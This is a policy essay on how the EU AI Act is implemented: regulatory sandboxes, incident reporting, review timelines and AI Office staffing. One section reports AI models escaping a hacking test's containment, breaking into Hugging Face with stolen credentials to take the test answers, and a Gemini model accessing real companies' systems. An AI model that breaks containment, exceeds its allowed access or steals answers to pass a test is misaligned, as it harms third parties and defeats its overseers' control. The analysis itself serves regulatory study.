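The argument is stronger for questions about method than for questions about scope. Vendors can still invent better bias tests after being told that ranking software is high-risk. A regulator could settle scope early, publish a provisional test with a review date, and let firms use another test if they can justify it. Deckenbrunnen and colleagues want uncertainty only "within reasonable bounds", but they don't specify how much is reasonable or for how long, the details a regulator would most need.

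Firms that experiment on the regulator's behalf should also get some protection. The AI Act bars authorities from fining sandbox participants for breaches of the Act if they keep to the agreed plan and follow the authorities' guidance in good faith. A vendor that tries the same method outside a sandbox does not get this protection.

### What sandboxes have shown

The best evidence on sandboxes comes from finance. The UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) opened the first one and had admitted 118 firms in five groups by April 2019. Each firm got a case officer and six months to test its product on a limited number of customers.

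*Inside the Regulatory Sandbox* (Cornelli, Doerr and colleagues, 2020) compared how much money firms raised before and after entering a sandbox, using later entrants as the control group. Entrants raised about 15%, or roughly $700,000, more over the next two years. A second comparison, with outside firms similar in age, industry, location and chief executive's sex, gave almost the same result. The published version, *Regulatory Sandboxes and Fintech Funding* (Cornelli, Doerr and colleagues, 2024), adds that entrants were more likely to survive and patented more.

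The FCA looked for firms with genuine innovations that needed its support, and investors might have favoured those firms anyway. Comparing early entrants with later ones removes much of this problem, because the FCA had approved both groups and their funding had followed similar trends before entry. But firms choose when to apply. A start-up whose product is nearly ready may apply to the sandbox and look for investors in the same few months, and money it was about to raise anyway would then look like an effect of the sandbox.

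The effect was strongest in the first two quarters after entry, and after four quarters it was small and no longer statistically significant. Cornelli and colleagues conclude that investors treated admission as a sign of quality. Firms whose chief executive had a legal background gained less, which suggests the FCA's guidance mattered too. The industry as a whole would have gained little if investors had merely moved money from firms outside the sandbox to firms inside it. That probably wasn't all that happened, because Hellmann, Montag and Vulkan (2022), in *The Impact of the Regulatory Sandbox on the FinTech Industry*, found evidence of positive spillovers.

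None of these results measures what the FCA learned. Buscemi and colleagues cite Hilary Allen's review of ten years of financial sandboxes, which found limited evidence that the benefits to participants led to better regulation. One possible reason, according to Lewis and colleagues, is that sandboxes are mainly designed to help the firms inside them.

AI sandboxes are newer, and there is less evidence about them. Spain started a pilot before the AI Act's high-risk duties applied, and in late 2025 its AI agency published 16 practical guides developed as part of the pilot. This is probably the clearest European case of a sandbox leading to guidance, although outsiders can't easily tell how much of the guides came from problems that participants ran into.

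Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, which opened in 2024, can relax some rules for a company while it tests a product. One of the office's first subjects was mental health chatbots, and it made an agreement with ElizaChat, a company developing one for teenagers. In March 2025, only a few months after the agreement, the state adopted a law on such chatbots that was informed by the office's work. Because the interval was so short, the law probably drew more on the office's research and consultations than on test results.

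Texas created its sandbox through a law that took effect in January 2026. Companies can test for up to 36 months and must report every quarter. The state agency in charge reports to the legislature each year and must include recommendations for changing the law. This requirement is useful because the agency has to consider what the tests mean for companies outside the sandbox.

Under the amended AI Act, every EU country must have at least one AI sandbox by 2 August 2027, a year later than originally planned. The high-risk duties for uses such as recruitment begin only four months after that. If sandbox projects take six months, as in the UK, a project that starts on the deadline will finish in February 2028, after vendors must already comply. Unless enough countries start early, the Commission will have to write most of its high-risk guidance without results from the sandboxes.

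In a pilot by EUSAiR, an EU project that helps countries prepare their sandboxes, the Italian start-up Covenance tested an AI agent it had built to help companies assess data protection risks. Testers got past the agent's safeguards, and Covenance added more. But Covenance had to pay to run the models, which limited the number of tests. Buscemi and colleagues write that EUSAiR "would refer" this observation to the AI Office, so it apparently hadn't done so yet. If firms in other sandboxes also have to pay to run the models, regulators will learn mostly about firms that can afford a lot of testing.

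No sandbox result appears to have changed a Commission guideline on the AI Act so far. Buscemi and colleagues point out that the Covenance pilot ran into a gap in the transparency rules, which the Commission filled when it published the code on AI-generated content on 10 June 2026. But the Commission had planned that code anyway, so the pilot probably made no difference.

### The Hugging Face incident

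In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test of their hacking skills. For the test, OpenAI had made the models less likely to refuse such tasks and confined them to an environment with no direct internet access, where they could install software only through an internal tool. According to OpenAI (2026), the models found a previously unknown flaw in that tool, reached a machine with internet access and targeted the AI platform Hugging Face as a possible source of the test's answers. They then broke into its servers, partly with stolen credentials, and took the answers from a database. Hugging Face detected and stopped the attack.

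The first steps in learning from the incident went quickly. Hugging Face had disclosed the break-in a week before OpenAI's announcement, and the OECD's *OpenAI AI Models Escape Containment and Hack Hugging Face* (2026), an entry in a public monitor of AI incidents, has the same date as that announcement. But a public monitor can only include incidents that somebody discloses.

Working out which rules applied was much harder. The AI Act excludes research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. The exclusion doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions, but the Act uses that phrase for planned trials, and OpenAI hadn't planned this one. Uuk's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (2026) summarises a New York Times report that places the breach in a "murky area" for enforcement.

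The attack also involved models with different legal statuses. GPT-5.6 Sol was already on the market, while a more capable one was a prototype that OpenAI says it never meant to release.

| Model | Does the AI Act apply? |
|---|---|
| Released model that the developer tests again | Probably |
| Prototype under test, never meant for release | Probably not |
| Prototype that the company uses for its own work | Disputed |

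Pistillo (2025) had examined the problem months earlier in *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act*, written for Apollo Research, which tests AI models. Pistillo thinks the Act arguably covers models that a company uses internally, except those built and used only for scientific research, but arguably doesn't cover testing before internal use. One argument for covering internal use applies only if the company uses the system in the EU, so a developer might avoid coverage on that ground by keeping the system in the United States.

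Other lawyers were also divided. Andrš (2026) warns companies in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* that the Act may cover models they never release. A Chinese legal commentary, Huxiu's *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026), argues that the Act has a structural gap because its duties depend on a company placing a model on the market.

It was also unclear whether OpenAI had to report the attack. Developers of models with systemic risk must report serious incidents to the AI Office. The Act's definition, quoted by DLA Piper (2025), covers deaths and serious harm to health, property or the environment, along with serious disruption of critical infrastructure and breaches of fundamental rights law. Stealing test answers doesn't obviously fit that definition. The code of practice is clearer, since it gives signatories such as OpenAI five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach.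 act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* notes that the code's reporting duties apply throughout a model's life, including before release.

Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, concludes that this incident was reportable but that future ones may not be. An attack by the prototype alone might not be reportable. In that case, a company would have less to report if it ran its riskiest tests only on models it never planned to sell, an outcome legislators are unlikely to have wanted.

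On a web page about its plans for 2026, the European Commission noted that stakeholders wanted clearer guidance on the Act's research exemptions, though its examples were pre-clinical research and medical products. Its September 2025 draft guidance on serious incidents covers high-risk systems and explicitly excludes general-purpose models (European Commission, 2025). MLex's *EU provides template for reporting serious incidents involving AI models* reports that the Commission has published a form for the most capable general-purpose models. A company can learn from such a form what to report, but probably not whether a test on a prototype counts.

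By 5 December 2026, 137 days after OpenAI's announcement, the Commission seems to have changed neither its guidelines nor the code in response. It had sent the companies questions, and the AI Office had briefed its advisers on recent incidents, so the people who could change the guidance had the information. There were also more cases by then. *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) reports that Google disclosed in September that a Gemini model had accessed the systems of three real companies during a test, after guessing credentials it treated as within the test's scope.

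Some delay was reasonable, since OpenAI published its full report only on 26 August, according to Huxiu, and the Commission was still asking for details in November. But leaving the question open does more harm with every new test of this kind, and the Commission could answer part of it now. It could explain that a released model remains covered while its developer tests it, and that the exclusion for testing ends when a model attacks someone else's systems. A company might challenge the second interpretation in court, but it would at least know the Commission's position.

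A guideline couldn't bring every prototype under the Act, because the exclusion is in the Act itself. The EU had just finished amending the Act and published the new text in the Official Journal three days after OpenAI's announcement. Pistillo points out that California's frontier AI law expressly requires large developers to assess catastrophic risks from their internal use of models.

### Reviews and the evidence they will have

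The Commission can change some parts of the AI Act, including the list of high-risk uses and the computing threshold for systemic risk, without a full new law. Under Article 112 of the version adopted in 2024, it must consider every year whether to change the lists of high-risk uses and prohibited practices. It must also evaluate the supervision system and some other parts of the Act by 2 August 2028, and the whole Act by 2 August 2029.

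If those dates still hold, postponing the high-risk duties has left the reviewers with much less experience to draw on.

| Duties for | Experience by August 2028: original plan | Now | Experience by August 2029: original plan | Now |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annex III uses, such as recruitment | 24 months | 8 months | 36 months | 20 months |
| AI in regulated products | 12 months | None | 24 months | 12 months |

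Eight months is probably too short for many enforcement cases to finish, so the 2028 evaluation may have to rely heavily on what firms say about their costs. Those costs come early and are easy to count, whereas a rejected job applicant may take years to prove discrimination. The Commission could therefore see more evidence of costs than of harm, and should be careful about loosening the rules based on that evaluation.

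Fixed review dates are still useful because the Commission has to review the Act even if nobody complains, but they are less useful for surprises such as the Hugging Face attack. Leaving the question about prototypes to the 2029 review would keep it open for three years, though the Commission can propose an amendment sooner, as it did with the postponement.

### Outside advisers and staff

The AI Act also created a scientific panel of independent experts, who can alert the AI Office to risks from general-purpose models. National authorities collect experience with high-risk systems, but they play little part in supervising general-purpose models, so the AI Office lacks that middle level there. Buscemi and colleagues suggest that the panel might partly fill this gap, but they note that nobody knows whether advisers without supervisory powers can.

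A separate advisory forum lets companies and civil society give their views. It first met on 19 June 2026, more than 22 months after the Act entered into force. Members met again on 16 November, elected two co-chairs, adopted rules of procedure and discussed whether to advise on AI agents or AI companions (European Commission, *The AI Act Advisory Forum holds its second meeting*). Between the two meetings, OpenAI and Google both disclosed that their models had broken into other companies' systems.

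Guidance on AI agents would be useful because the European Commission's FAQ says that a model's autonomy and use of tools can be decisive in designating it as having systemic risk, but developers can't tell from this how much autonomy is enough. People affected by these systems have even less influence than developers. Lewis and colleagues point out that the Act gives those affected little formal role beyond rights such as complaining to an authority or asking for an explanation of a decision.

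The AI Office also needs enough staff to use the feedback it receives. The New York Times report from late September put the office's AI safety unit at about 40 people, which may not be the same group as the 36 that Stan reported in July. Uuk reports that Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament from Commission President Ursula von der Leyen's own party, complained that the Commission's working methods don't suit such fast-changing technology.

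The office has broad formal powers. Under the 2026 rules on evaluations, published on EUR-Lex, the Commission can demand access to a model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour), its source code and the infrastructure that hosts it. Suppose a thorough evaluation takes four people three months, or one person-year. If 36 staff could spend a third of their time on evaluations, they would complete 12 a year. That might cover the leading models once, but not every major update. The same people would also have to read companies' answers, follow up incidents and rewrite guidance, and guidance is the easiest of these jobs to put off.

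The AI Office could avoid some repeat questions by publishing a list of the unclear points that firms and authorities report, with the date of each report and how the office responded. Outsiders could then measure how long the guidance takes to change after a problem is reported, a figure that no regulator in this field seems to publish.
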